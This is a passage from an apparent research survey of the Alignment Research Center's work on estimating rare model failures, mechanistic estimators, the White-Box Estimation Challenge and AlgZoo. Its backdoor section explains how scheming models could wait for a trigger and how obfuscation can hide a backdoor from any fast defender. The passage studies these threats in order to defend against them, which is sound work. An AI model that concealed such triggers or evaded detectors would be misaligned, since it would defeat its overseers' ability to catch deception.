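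*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model instead of the unsafe copy. The method pauses the model partway through its responses, groups the unfinished responses, and devotes more of the sampling budget to the groups that seem more likely to lead to the rare output.

These methods could help a company with ordinary rare failures. They are less suited to a model that waits for a signal, because each needs some trace of the failure to appear in tests or in a related model. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses a method that forecasts failures after release from the worst scores in a test set. Its forecasts are usually too high, which is safer than too low, but this margin shrinks or disappears when the test set misses a rare kind of input on which the model often fails, such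 as the letters from 2032 for the letter-answering network.

### Can the estimates be good enough?

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who criticised MAD, was even more pessimistic about LPE. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended Matolcsi's posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections. Matolcsi considered the 2024 experiments a negative result for ARC because the method based on ARC's ideas had performed worse than the baseline. He still thought it could be useful to train against rough estimates, using much simpler tools than ARC had in mind.

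One of his objections is that properties of a prompt may be correlated for reasons outside the model. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties were independent, the probability of a prompt having all three would be (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². But unkind prompts may also tend to be untrue because of the people who write them, and even a complete explanation of the network might not include this correlation.

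ARC answers that an estimate only has to account for information the model contains. If the weights reflect a link between unkindness and untruth, the explanation should include it, and if they don't, a scheming model can't exploit the link either. Matolcsi found this reasonable, but thought it gave up on predicting ordinary misbehaviour, because a model usually contains no information about how often prompts will trigger it.

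He also doubted that anyone could make such estimates for realistic behaviour. One example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words as a prompt, writes at least a hundred words and ends with "I want to kill you". A great many stories could lead to that ending, and he saw no way to add up their probabilities.

ARC accepts that accurate estimates are computationally infeasible in general, and aims for estimates that use the same information as the training process. Suppose a model misbehaves when its input solves a logical puzzle with 100 clauses, and a random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. Treating the clauses as independent gives (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. This is a fair estimate if the puzzle was chosen at random. If training selected an unusually easy puzzle, the estimate is much too low, but the training process had the information needed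 to select that puzzle. ARC hopes to run a process alongside training that starts with an estimate for a random network and revises it as training changes the network.

Matolcsi spent a year at ARC trying to understand what it means for a model or its training to "know" a probability, and still couldn't explain it. He argued that if this probability is the chance a scheming model assigns to its signal while planning, extracting it is the same problem as ELK.

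A very small probability can also be smaller than the error in its estimate. In an old example of Christiano's, a model behaves well until it reads the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is very hard to factor. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but the red team can't supply them. If the red team fills in random numbers of the right size, the chance of including a correct factor is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. An estimator with an error of 10⁻¹² couldn't distinguish this model from a harmless one, and training to lower the estimate would respond to the error and leave the trigger in place. An estimator that multiplied probabilities might keep its error in proportion to the answer, but a single overlooked correlation could still cause an error far larger than the probability being estimated.

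ARC's proposed solution is to let the red team describe a distribution that nobody can sample, such as "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048". The model nearly always misbehaves on that distribution, so the probability is no longer small. Hilton suggests the same for inputs that a scrambling function turns into a long string of zeros. Importance sampling would be useless here because it needs actual inputs, but an estimator that works from the description might succeed. But the red team would have to think of the right description, and a scheming model could choose a signal that nobody else expects. ARC's answer is again to use what the model knows, but Matolcsi knew of no proposal for doing so.

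## Matching random sampling on untrained networks

Until ARC went back to simple networks in 2025, its researchers had been looking for better deductive estimates without any standard for when an estimate was good enough. ARC's *Competing with sampling* set one. For the same amount of computation, an estimate deduced from a network's structure should be at least as accurate as one obtained by running the network on random inputs.

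Sampling is a demanding standard because it works on any network, whatever its internal structure. If the output has variance V, the average of N random runs has an expected squared error of V/N.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls its conjecture the *matching sampling principle* (MSP). It concerns a network M with weights θ, whose input consists of two random bit strings, a context c and a remainder x. An estimator G tries to estimate the network's average output over all x for a given c. It receives θ, c, a tolerance ε and a *mechanistic explanation* π, a formal description of the network's structure that people need not be able to read.

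According to the MSP, every architecture M has an estimator G, and every choice of weights θ has an explanation π no longer than a constant times θ, such that for every ε above 0:

1. G takes no longer than a constant times 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. On average over random contexts, G's squared error is no larger than the error of 1/ε² random samples:

   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

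3. G is mechanistic.

For example, ε = 0.01 allows as much time as about 10,000 runs of the network. If the network outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 0.25, so the squared error must be at most 0.0001 × 0.25 = 0.000025, which means a typical error of half a percentage point.

ARC's first version had no context c, so the explanation π could contain the average output and G could copy it. A 40-bit context allows about a trillion different averages, far too many to list in a π for a network of fifty thousand weights, so G has to compute the average for whichever context it receives. ARC reasons that an estimator that captures a network's structure should handle many kinds of questions about the network, as long as nobody picks the questions to defeat it.

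The conjecture is bold because it covers every architecture. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a match between two chess networks. If the conjecture is true, an estimator could predict how often one network beats the other by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

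ARC's case for the MSP starts from a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a simple heuristic argument predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling would reveal the difference after about 10,000 runs. Over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, such a difference can't be an accident, so something in the circuit must cause it. For example, different gates may share inputs, which makes their values correlated. An explanation π can describe this correlation, and G can then correct its estimate without running the circuit.

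Alternatively, only the first ten bits might affect the output. There are then 1,024 distinct cases, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of them. The 49 per cent has no deeper explanation, so π contains only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and G uses its time to check cases. If G has time to check 512, it estimates 0.5 for each of the rest. Its expected squared error is 512 × 0.25 / 1,024² ≈ 0.00012, compared with 0.25/512 ≈ 0.00049 for 512 random samples.

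That is only four times better than sampling. Cases like this are why the MSP requires an estimator only to match sampling, not to greatly improve on it. ARC hopes that an estimator that can match sampling on every network will do far better on trained networks, because they have much more structure for π to describe.

### What "mechanistic" means

G has to treat its test runs as the deductive estimator did in the earlier example of a program with a million inputs. If a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and G then runs the network on a hundred n-bit inputs and gets 1 each time, it should return 100/2ⁿ, whereas a sampler would return 1. G may return 1 only if π explains why the output is always 1.

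In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center applies this ban on extrapolation to "any object", including the network's parts. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 samples, the estimator may not conclude that they generally do. It also may not build a complicated object out of the network and sample from that instead. It may run the network, even on randomly chosen inputs, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from the results.

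A mechanistic estimate can also be very inaccurate. Winer gives the example of estimating the share of numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. The estimator starts from one half and treats different numbers as unrelated, so checking a thousand of them barely changes its estimate. If a hidden pattern made even counts much more common, sampling would reveal it long before this estimator did. If the MSP holds, some π would describe the pattern.

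ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its researchers mostly agree on which algorithms qualify, and so far this agreement has been enough to guide their own work. It is less useful for handing the work to AI systems, which do much better with a target that a computer can check.

For about six months ARC tried to find such a target. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) conjectured that a mechanistic estimator can always beat random sampling by at least a little. Sampling's squared error is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of the errors over every N grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. The conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this sum finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. If this had been true, people or AI systems might have found mechanistic estimators just by searching for ones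 with a finite sum.

They found estimators of this kind for several problems. As they were about to release the work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC verified with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample refutes only a version of the conjecture that measures computation by how many values an estimator looks up, and extending it to ordinary computation may need an extra assumption. Still, Hilton and colleagues consider the main conjecture very likely false.

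The finite total was also an imperfect criterion for calling a method mechanistic. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample inputs more evenly than chance would, often achieve it without being mechanistic.

The counterexample doesn't refute the MSP, which requires only that mechanistic estimates match random sampling. But it is evidence against a belief Christiano attributed to ARC a few months earlier in *Returning to ARC*, that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method "for all problems". Hilton and colleagues call the result only a small negative update on ARC's deeper conjectures. However, they now think spending about a person-year on the problem was a mistake, even given what they knew then, because AI systems were predictably close to being able to solve it for them.

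### Random half-spaces

The first problem ARC solved to the new standard has no trained weights, so it needs no π. It involves k random directions v₁, …, v_k in n-dimensional space. Each direction vᵢ defines a half-space, the set of points x for which vᵢ·x is at least 0. The problem is to estimate the chance that a random x lies in all k half-spaces, which is also the chance that k neurons in a one-layer random network are all active.

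With two half-spaces, one can check the answer by hand. Suppose their directions are 60 degrees apart. They overlap in a wedge of 120 degrees out of 360, so 1/3 of all points lie in both. Treating them as independent would give 1/4, since each contains half of all points.

ARC's method replaces the sharp edge of a half-space with a polynomial. Let h₁(x) be 1 inside the first half-space and 0 outside it, and let each coordinate of x come from a standard bell curve. The best approximation to h₁ that uses only a constant and a straight-line term is

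h₁(x) ≈ 1/2 + (v₁·x)/√(2π).

Multiplying this by h₂(x) and averaging over x gives

1/4 + (v₁·v₂)/(2π) = 0.25 + 0.5/6.28 ≈ 0.330,

which is already close to 1/3.

When there are more half-spaces, the algorithm multiplies the current polynomial by the next h, replaces the product with the polynomial of degree d or less that best approximates it, and repeats. Without the replacement, the expression would soon become too complicated to handle. Finally, the algorithm outputs the polynomial's exact average. To compete with sampling, d has to be the largest whole number for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². In 100 dimensions, with a million samples, d is 3. The hard part was making the algorithm run as fast as sampling.

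The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the method to other quantities that can be computed by multiplying random factors one at a time. After each multiplication, the algorithm keeps the parts of the expression most likely to affect the final average and discards the rest. It chooses them based on how the remaining factors will be generated, without using their actual values. The method also works for counting the solutions of a random logical puzzle in which every clause has three terms. On both problems it roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

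ARC is further behind on the permanent of a random grid of 0s and 1s. Computing a permanent means choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplying those entries, and adding up the products for every possible choice. It also has no general solution for half-spaces whose directions are correlated or come from a learning algorithm.

### Wide random networks

Wu and colleagues applied the same standard to *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), the plainest type of neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and then applies an activation function, usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The network has L hidden layers with n neurons each. The weights are drawn independently from a bell curve with variance 2/n, and the inputs from a standard bell curve. The algorithm receives the weights of one network and must estimate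 that network's average output over these inputs. Most earlier theory of wide random networks doesn't answer this question, because it fixes the input and averages over the weights.

A single second-layer neuron illustrates the difficulty. Suppose it computes ReLU(a − b), where a = ReLU(x₁) and b = ReLU(x₂) for independent inputs x₁ and x₂. The difference a − b has average 0 and variance 0.682. If it followed a bell curve, the neuron's average output would be 0.399 × √0.682 ≈ 0.329. The true average is 0.282, so this estimate is about 17 per cent too high. The error arises because a and b are both 0 a quarter of the time, so their difference doesn't follow a bell curve.

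In a wide network, each neuron adds up many such terms, and the total is much closer to a bell curve. The remaining difference appears in the higher cumulants, which measure relationships among several values at once. Wu and colleagues therefore used cumulant propagation, ARC's 2022 method, to track cumulants up to order K from layer to layer.

The 2022 version would not have been accurate enough. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, so approximations that ignore its higher powers get better as the network widens. A neuron's variance does not shrink with width, so the new algorithm gives special treatment to cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. When K is odd, it also tracks one more number, a sum of cumulants of the next order up. Without these two changes, the error stopped falling as the network got wider.

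At fixed depth, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of around n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total, to reach a squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues proved that, for fixed-depth networks with polynomial activation functions, their basic algorithm reaches the same accuracy in the same time, up to a constant factor. A second version, which stores the higher cumulants in compressed form, takes time of order n/ε², which is n times faster, provided the target squared error is at most about 1/n².

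The theorems show that the algorithm beats random sampling once the network is wide enough, but they don't give the width required. They also don't cover ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues think they could extend the proofs to it with more work. They conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. If so, doubling the depth L could multiply the squared error by 16 when K is 4.

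The researchers tested ReLU networks between 4 and 256 neurons wide, with 2 to 12 hidden layers and K from 1 to 4. They took the average of about 17 billion random runs as the true answer. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

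These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in wall-clock time, because nobody has seriously tried to make the code fast.

### Rare events and training without samples

ARC wants such estimates mainly to find failures that are too rare to sample. To test this, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that the network returned 1 when a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output the probability of an unusual event. The networks had four hidden layers and were 256 neurons wide. The algorithm used K = 3 and about as much computation as 5,695 random runs.

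With that many runs, sampling becomes worse than guessing 0 once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was still under 30 per cent at probabilities a hundred times lower, or roughly two in a million. It kept beating sampling and three other baselines until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower. This is much better than ARC's activation-based estimators did on small language models in 2024, but the problem is also much easier, because those models were trained transformers, whereas here both the weights and the inputs follow simple formulas.

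The estimates vary smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use them to train a network without running it on any input. Wu and colleagues took a random "teacher" network with layers of 16 neurons and trained a "student" with layers of 8 to imitate it, using only the estimated difference between their outputs. The student learned well, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on samples. It may have been less efficient because the student's weights stop being random as soon as training begins, and the algorithm's accuracy is guaranteed only for random weights.

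Such training might still make models safer, because if the estimate included the probability of a disaster, training could adjust the weights to make the disaster less likely, even if ordinary training never encountered one. The demonstration didn't test this, since nothing in the student's task was rare or dangerous.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts programming contests, invited the public to improve on these algorithms. Entrants in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge wrote programs that took the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated the average output of every neuron. They could use any method, including plain sampling, and could use language models without limit. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

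The contest limited arithmetic operations instead of running time, so that faster hardware gave no advantage. The last column shows roughly how many ordinary runs of the network each budget would pay for:

| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Operations per network | Equivalent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 32,000 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 65,000 |
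| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 65,000 |

The score was the squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the budget used, so lower scores were better. In Phase 2, any share below 10 per cent counted as 10 per cent. Phase 1 had $50,000 in prizes and Phase 2 had $100,000. According to AIcrowd, the planned Phase 2 prizes were $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 for the three best scores, and $20,000 for the entry whose ideas were most useful to ARC's research.

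Contrary to ARC's expectation, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026) describes one such entry, which ran the network on a fixed set of inputs chosen for their geometric arrangement and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

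Other entries mixed the two approaches. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* describes one that used quasi-Monte Carlo sampling for the first 31 layers and a formula for the last, with further corrections, some learned from examples. A few teams, including Team Puffi, avoided sampling altogether. Cipo describes Team Puffi's method in *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*. One entrant tried both approaches and reports in *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* that the cumulant method scored 1.77 × 10⁻⁶, nearly six times worse than their sampling entry.

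This is expected from the conjectured error (L/n)ᴷ, since a network 32 layers deep and only 256 neurons wide is a bad case for cumulants. For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to make methods like ARC's more competitive. A win for mechanistic methods in Phase 2 is therefore evidence about wider, shallower networks, but little evidence about deep, narrow ones.

504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes a one-person entry that ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard in September. ARC's own algorithm with K = 3 would have needed 3.7 times the budget on the new networks, so 504aldo compressed it to run on about a quarter of the budget. The entry also approximated the fourth-order cumulants by multiplying the covariances in each layer by a single number, which halved the error with almost no extra computation. The entry scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. By 504aldo's measurements,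 the sampling methods that had done best in Phase 1 scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ on the new networks, more than 200 times worse.

Whether this entry is mechanistic depends on how strictly one defines the word. It never runs the network on sampled inputs, but 504aldo fitted the multipliers to eight example networks, which assumes that new networks will resemble those eight. The same question arises for Pepper's (2026) Phase 1 entry, described in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, which used no samples when estimating but had learned part of its procedure through training. An algorithm can avoid sampling and still rely on the kind of extrapolation that ARC wants to rule out. This extrapolation is fairly harmless for networks with independent random weights, because they are much alike, but it would be risky for a trained network that might differ from the examples in some important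 way.

The leaders had not published their methods when 504aldo wrote. The top entry had a squared error of 1.71 × 10⁻⁸ and used 16 per cent of the budget, for a score of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. 504aldo could not explain how it used so little of the budget, and guessed that it relied on an entirely different representation. The top entry probably used an analytic method, or a mixture dominated by one, because sampling was so far behind.

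Submissions closed on 17 October. The prizes depend on a re-run with new networks, not on the public leaderboard. One participant said the winners would be announced on 15 November.

### Why random weights are the easy case

Wu and colleagues still don't know how to match sampling on random networks when the number of layers grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the required accuracy keeps rising. ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder, because they reuse the same weights at every step, which lets complicated structure arise even by chance.

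The Alignment Research Center compares its result on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, and the inductive step would be to update the estimate each time training changes them. The base case needs no explanation π because nobody selected the weights, so they contain nothing to explain. The activations are close to bell curves, so the algorithm can safely ignore most higher-order cumulants.

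After training, the ignored terms may no longer cancel. Suppose the algorithm ignores 10,000 small terms, each of which would move its estimate up or down by 0.001. With random weights, the directions are unrelated, so the terms mostly cancel and the total error is typically about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. Gradient descent may instead produce weights that make all the terms push the same way, if that reduces the loss. The error is then 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. To correct it, the estimator needs a π that identifies which of the ignored terms have become important.

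## Explaining trained networks

An estimate for a trained network requires an explanation π. ARC hopes to build this explanation during training, because it may be too hard to find from the finished weights, even though they determine everything the network does. In 2024, ARC proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a circuit can contain a mechanism that no fast program can find by examining the circuit.

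### A game between an attacker and a defender

The 2024 result concerns backdoors, the hidden triggers that ARC had recommended as a test for MAD. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats a deceptive model as a special kind of backdoored one. In the letter-answering example, the original model always answers honestly, the backdoored model is the one that turns dishonest, and the trigger is a letter from 2032. The analogy is imperfect because ordinary training, rather than a person, would have to produce this trigger.

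Cryptographers had shown in 2022 that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no fast program can find by examining the model, even with access to all its weights. But a defender may not have to judge the model in advance. It might be enough to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this task as a game:

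1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f that answers yes or no.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\*. It must disagree with f on x\*, but may disagree with f on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, each half the time. The defender can read the whole function and must say which case it is.

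Defence is possible because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, so a defender could not tell which was backdoored.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on the *VC dimension* d of the class of functions the attacker can choose from. d is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no outputs. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of weights. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

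To win, the defender learns many functions, each from a new sample of the suspect function's answers, and raises the alarm if their majority vote on the input in question differs from the suspect function's answer. Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs has at most a 20 per cent chance of including one on which f and f\* disagree, so most of the learned functions resemble f. Each of them is wrong on a new input at most 1,000/200,000 = 0.5 per cent of the time. With enough votes, the defender wins at least 98.5 per cent of games.

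This helps little against a deceptive model, because its trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is in training, rather than being random. ARC also points out that learning a new model from scratch could reproduce the deception, since learning produced it in the first place.

### Defences that read the mechanism

The exact voting strategy also takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues proved that a fast defender can protect any class of functions that a fast program can learn from examples. The reverse isn't always true. One counterexample is a collection of random functions, each with one input whose answer somebody may have overridden. Nobody can learn a random function from a modest number of examples, but the defender only has to check whether the input is the overridden one.

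Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the inputs are random strings of bits. One input in 2³⁰ reaches a given leaf that is 30 checks deep, so at most 1,000 in 2³⁰, or about one in a million, reach any leaf at least that deep.

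Suppose f and f\* disagree on fewer than one input in 2⁶⁰, and that the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in f and at depth b in f\*. The two trees also disagree on every other input that reaches the same two leaves, and such inputs make up at least one in 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ. So a + b must be more than 60, and at least one of the two leaves must be more than 30 questions deep. The leaf in f is almost never that deep, because the trigger was random. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches a leaf more than 30 questions deep, which requires running the tree only once.

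Christiano and colleagues call a defence like this *mechanistic*, because it examines how the function computes its answer, without comparing that answer with others. They hoped that something similar could find the part of a deceptive model that infers it is no longer in training. But they had few examples, and simple checks are easy to evade. Thomas Read, who helped with the paper, found a logical formula with a backdoor that exactly one input triggers. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each combination of values at least one time in eight, so no gate does anything unusual when the backdoor is triggered.

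### Obfuscation

No fast defence exists for circuits in general, which can express roughly what neural networks can, under the cryptographic assumptions that one-way functions exist and that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. An indistinguishability obfuscator is a fast program that scrambles a circuit without changing its behaviour. If two circuits of the same size always give the same outputs, no fast program can tell which one a scrambled version came from. Cryptographers constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied assumptions.

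The attacker starts with a function f whose answers look like coin flips to anyone without a secret key K, and scrambles it. After learning the trigger x\*, the attacker makes a "punctured" copy of the key, which gives the right answer everywhere except at x\* and reveals nothing about f(x\*). The attacker then builds the backdoored circuit f\* using the punctured key, writes in the wrong answer for x\*, and scrambles the circuit too.

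A fast defender can do hardly better than guess whether it has been given f or f\*, which disagree only on x\*. Both can be compared with a third circuit that uses the punctured key but has the right answer for x\* written in. This circuit behaves exactly like f, so the scrambling makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f\* only in the written-in answer, and without K the right answer looks like a coin flip, so the defender can't tell that f\* has the wrong one.

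A defender who had K could easily win by computing the correct answer for x\* and comparing it with the circuit's output. The attacker used K to build the circuit, but nobody can recover K from the finished circuit. ARC takes this as a hint that a record of how a network was made may reveal something hidden in the finished network.

Christiano and colleagues thought it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their construction, and a method could fail on some artificial circuit but still work on everything gradient descent finds. They thought it much more plausible that training would obfuscate a network in a looser sense, since researchers already find trained networks very hard to read. ARC looks for methods that work in the worst case, so for ARC the theorem is reason enough not to rely on finished weights. Watching the training may not be enough either, because K gives the defender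 the answer directly and nobody has shown that a record of gradient descent contains anything comparable. ARC has suggested studying a version of the game in which the defender can follow the attacker's computations.

### Building the explanation during training

The matching sampling principle states only that a good explanation exists. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* adds a version in which an algorithm has to find it. A training algorithm T takes a random seed s, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, and produces the weights T(s). An explaining algorithm E receives the same seed, so it can follow every step, and produces the explanation π = E(s). The estimator must match sampling on average over seeds, and E must satisfy

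Time(E) ≤ constant × Time(T).

If E takes as long as T, producing a model takes twice as long. ARC calls this "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". The 100 per cent overhead is five times the 20 per cent that Christiano said in 2017 he would be happy with, though still far below a level that would make the method useless.

Some facts about a network can be explained only by following its training. Suppose T generates a million random networks, measures the average output of each, and keeps the one with the highest. That network's average will typically be almost five standard deviations above the mean. Its weights may contain no structure that accounts for this, because its high average was due to chance. But E follows the selection, so it can record in π that the network is an extreme case. The estimator has to use this information without verifying it, since π contains no proof.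 ARC accepts that because this version of the principle already requires the estimates to be accurate on average over the randomness in training.

ARC hopes that every time the model learns a fact, E will add the same fact to π. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer gives the example of a chemical that improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. If a model has learned this and no human has, people reviewing its plan to use the chemical might approve it, but a π-based estimate of the chance of catastrophe should rise. Such an estimator would be close to the overseer Christiano tried to define in 2019, which knows everything the model has learned. Winer thinks extracting all these facts from a finished model would be infeasible. Some people have asked him whether ARC is in effect training a second model that is sure to be honest, and he considers that "very loosely correct".

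Nobody yet knows how E should turn a step of gradient descent into a change in π. ARC has suggested describing structure as compression, which might let it reuse its methods for random networks, but it acknowledges in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that this doesn't quite work. A network might begin by applying a one-way function to its own weights, and the structure that matters could then be in the function's output, where a description of the weights would miss it.

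Matolcsi raised the practical difficulty that companies often continue training a model they already have. If a company made its base model in 2024 with no explainer running, the record of how its structure arose is gone, and ARC might have to ask the company to start again. Even with a new model, E has to begin during pre-training, when the model is only learning to predict text, and produce an explanation general enough to answer later questions about vaults or takeovers. ARC replied that pre-training already gives a model general abilities that a little further training can direct to almost any task, so an explanation of pre-training might be just as adaptable. Matolcsi accepted that this was possible in theory but found the prospect daunting.

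### A network with one trained layer

ARC's first serious attempt to explain a trained network used a simple one, with n₀ inputs, one hidden layer of n₁ neurons, and one output. The hidden layer is very wide, and its weights stay random. Gradient descent trains only the weights v that combine the hidden neurons into the output. The estimator has to match sampling for every possible v, on average over the random layer.

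Cumulant propagation isn't suitable, because it drops the high-order cumulants and v might make exactly those the largest. ARC works instead with the function f that takes the input to the value just before the final activation. A polynomial can approximate f closely, and the polynomial's coefficients determine its average, its variance and all its higher cumulants. For example, if x is a single input from a standard bell curve and

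f(x) = 2x + 3(x² − 1),

then f has an average of 0 and a variance of 2² + 2 × 3² = 22. With several inputs there is a list of coefficients for the straight-line terms, a square grid for the quadratic terms, a cube for the cubic terms, and so on.

In ARC's method, π consists of these coefficients. A network with 10 inputs and 10,000 hidden neurons has 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 of them up to the cubic terms, far fewer than its 10,000 trained weights. ARC believes E can also learn them as training proceeds. This is plausible because f is a sum of fixed hidden neurons weighted by v, so a training step that changes v changes each coefficient by a similar sum.

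The unsolved step is computing the cumulants from the coefficients, which requires an infinite sum. If the hidden layer is vastly larger than the input, the estimator has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. Otherwise it has to identify which terms are small enough to ignore, a problem on which ARC had made progress in 2025 but had not finished. The example also leaves out much of what makes trained networks difficult to explain. Since the hidden layer never changes, the network can't learn to detect anything new and can only reweight what its random neurons already respond to.

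### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks in which training adjusted every weight. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple tasks on lists of numbers. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 4, 9, 7, the answer is the third position. ARC counts a network as explained if it can produce a good mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy.

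These networks read one number at a time. After each number x, they update their hidden neurons h by

h ← ReLU(Wh + ux),

where W is a grid of weights and u a list of weights. When the list ends, another grid of weights converts h into a score for every position, and the highest score is the answer.

The smallest network ARC describes has two hidden neurons and 10 weights. It reads only two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand, with every weight set to +1 or −1. If it reads 5 and then 3, its neurons are (5, 0) after the first number. The second step gives (−5 + 3, 5 − 3) = (−2, 2), which ReLU turns into (0, 2). The first neuron ends up holding any amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and the second neuron holds any amount by which the first exceeds the second. Here only the second neuron is positive, so the network picks the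 second position.

The trained network has the same pattern of signs with less tidy values, and makes about one mistake in 13,000. Each pair of numbers is a point on a plane, and the plane divides into six wedges. Within each wedge, the difference between the two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive a₀ and a₁. In four of the wedges, comparing a₀ with a₁ is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network fails only when the two numbers are nearly the same. The share of mistakes is therefore about

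1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000.

Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to show this. Under surprise accounting, the explanation takes 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the four wedges and 22 for the two near-equalities. That is plausibly about as much selection as training applied to the weights, and ARC's standard for a full understanding is that the two amounts match.

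A network for lists of three has 32 weights and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC analysed it in a similar way, using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network.

The next network ARC studied closely has 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. It has far too many regions for anyone to check one by one, but ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. A third holds the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one. The other two hold the same gap, except that each leaves out one earlier number when finding the largest. Leaving numbers out helps the network find the second-largest number.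 In the list 4, 9, 7, leaving out the 4 or the 7 gives a maximum of 9, but leaving out the 9 gives 7, the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99 per cent of the time.

But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons are densely connected to one another, and ARC couldn't match them to neurons in the handmade version. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and ARC has no account of how the errors add up. It therefore can't deduce the 95.3 per cent figure as efficiently as sampling would measure it. ARC has made this a public challenge and would consider a solution a major breakthrough. To prevent a method from succeeding by luck on one network, ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights and checking the estimates over many altered copies.

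A commenter on *Returning to ARC* reported solving the challenge with a tool that computes the accuracy from the weights. It gave 0.953019, exactly the same as sampling. A match to six decimal places would be odd for an independent prediction, because even ten million random lists would leave an uncertainty of about 0.00007 in the sampled figure. Such a match would be more likely if the tool sorted the mistakes on a fixed set of lists into categories. The commenter's code is private, and the comment doesn't compare how much computation the method and sampling require.

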